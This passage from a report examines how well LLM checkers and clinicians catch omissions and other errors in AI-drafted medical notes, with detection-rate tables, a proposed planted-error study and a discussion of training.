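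Fox and colleagues think the cause is that an omission leaves no text in the note for the model to check. The model can compare a wrong dose with the transcript, but the question "is anything missing?" doesn't direct it to any particular fact. Their remedy is to have the model first list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one is in the note. The table gives the share of notes that each approach flagged.

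| Approach | Notes with an omission | Clean notes |
|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the note is accurate and complete (yes or no, eight times) | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Ask for a score for accuracy and completeness (eight times) | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List the facts, then check each in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check the facts in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Listing the facts helps, but the better of the two methods still misses over 60% of the incomplete notes. Both do badly when a fact missing from one section appears elsewhere in the note, for example when a finding is gone from the examination section but the diagnosis still mentions it. The team chose the cut-offs for both methods after seeing the results and had to reset them for real scribe notes, so a hospital shouldn't expect the same rates.

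At the rate in the team's audit, 1,000 scribe notes would include 154 with an omission. The single-prompt method would flag about 57 of them, along with about 52 clean notes. Nearly half the flags would be false alarms, and about 97 incomplete notes would have no flag. If doctors took the lack of a flag to mean that a note was complete, the checker could make those omissions even harder to notice.

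These results also explain why the models in *MedFactEval* could do so well. A physician had already listed the facts, so the models never had to work out what was missing. The checker that Stanford researchers used on replies to patients had no such list.

### A study with planted errors

Fox and colleagues point out that doctors, unlike the models, may not miss omissions more often than other errors. They cite a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught a quarter to a third of both omissions and objective errors. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed the errors. According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the physicians dealt with the errors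 inadequately.

The study included only four errors, too few to learn much about each kind. Edits also don't show what a physician noticed. The Indian eye surgeons, for example, left in advice they disagreed with. A fuller version for discharge summaries could work as follows.

The researchers would start with drafts that clinicians have checked thoroughly against the chart, then make copies that each contain one inaccuracy, fabrication or omission. Planting omissions takes care because a note may repeat the same fact. In Fox and colleagues' notes, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place, and 44% of their attempts to remove every mention of a fact failed a later check. The researchers would also need to match the errors for seriousness, or a low detection rate for omissions might only mean that the missing facts were trivial.

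Each clinician would review 12 drafts, of which three were faulty, one with each kind of error. If most drafts were faulty, clinicians would soon become suspicious. The session would have three parts:

1. The clinician edits each draft until it is ready to sign, with the full chart available. Nobody mentions planted errors. The software records the time taken and which documents the clinician opens.
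2. The software locks the edited text. The clinician then marks anything wrong or missing in the original draft, and says whether they noticed it while editing and, if so, why they left it.
3. After the last draft, the clinician sees each original draft beside a physician's summary of the same stay and chooses the one they would rather receive.

Suppose 120 clinicians take part, so that the drafts contain 120 planted omissions. If clinicians correct 36, notice another 14 without correcting them, and miss 70, the detection rate is 42% and the correction rate is 30%. The second part of the session depends on memory, and some clinicians will claim to have noticed more than they did. The record of which documents they opened would be a partial check on their claims.

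Clinicians state their preference last because an overall impression can distort an error count, as it did when crowd workers marked more factual errors in irrelevant texts. This order also lets researchers see whether clinicians preferred a draft with an error they had found or one with an error they had missed. But clinicians who have just searched for errors may judge the drafts more harshly than raters normally do. A second group could state a preference without searching for errors first, and comparing the groups would show how much the search changes preferences.

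The clean drafts are needed to count the correct statements that clinicians wrongly change.

### Training alone

Hospitals can run a course more easily than they can rebuild their software. William Small, who led the NYU study, told Becker's that users need to know which errors the AI makes and that it can convince them it is right. Medical schools are starting to teach this. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students attended a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then practised with a chatbot in a web application.

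There is little evidence that training is enough. The Lahore physicians did much worse with flawed advice despite their course. In the trial of warnings, the registration required at least 10 hours of training for everyone, so the 7.6-point gain came on top of training. This suggests that the course had left room for improvement.

Training can't make a chart quicker to search, so if clinicians miss fabrications because checking takes too long, links from the draft to the chart should help more. Training may help most with omissions, because doctors can learn to list the patient's main problems before opening the draft, and links don't provide that list.

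The planted-error study could test this by randomly assigning clinicians to no help, training, links or both. With 60 clinicians in each group, it could reliably show a rise in the detection rate for one kind of error from 50% to 75%, but not a much smaller one. If the trained group caught more errors but also changed more correct statements, the course would have made clinicians more suspicious rather than better at checking. If the group caught more only by spending twice as long on each draft, the hospital would have to decide whether the improvement was worth the time. The researchers should also repeat the test months later, since clinicians may forget a course and stop noticing a warning they see every day.
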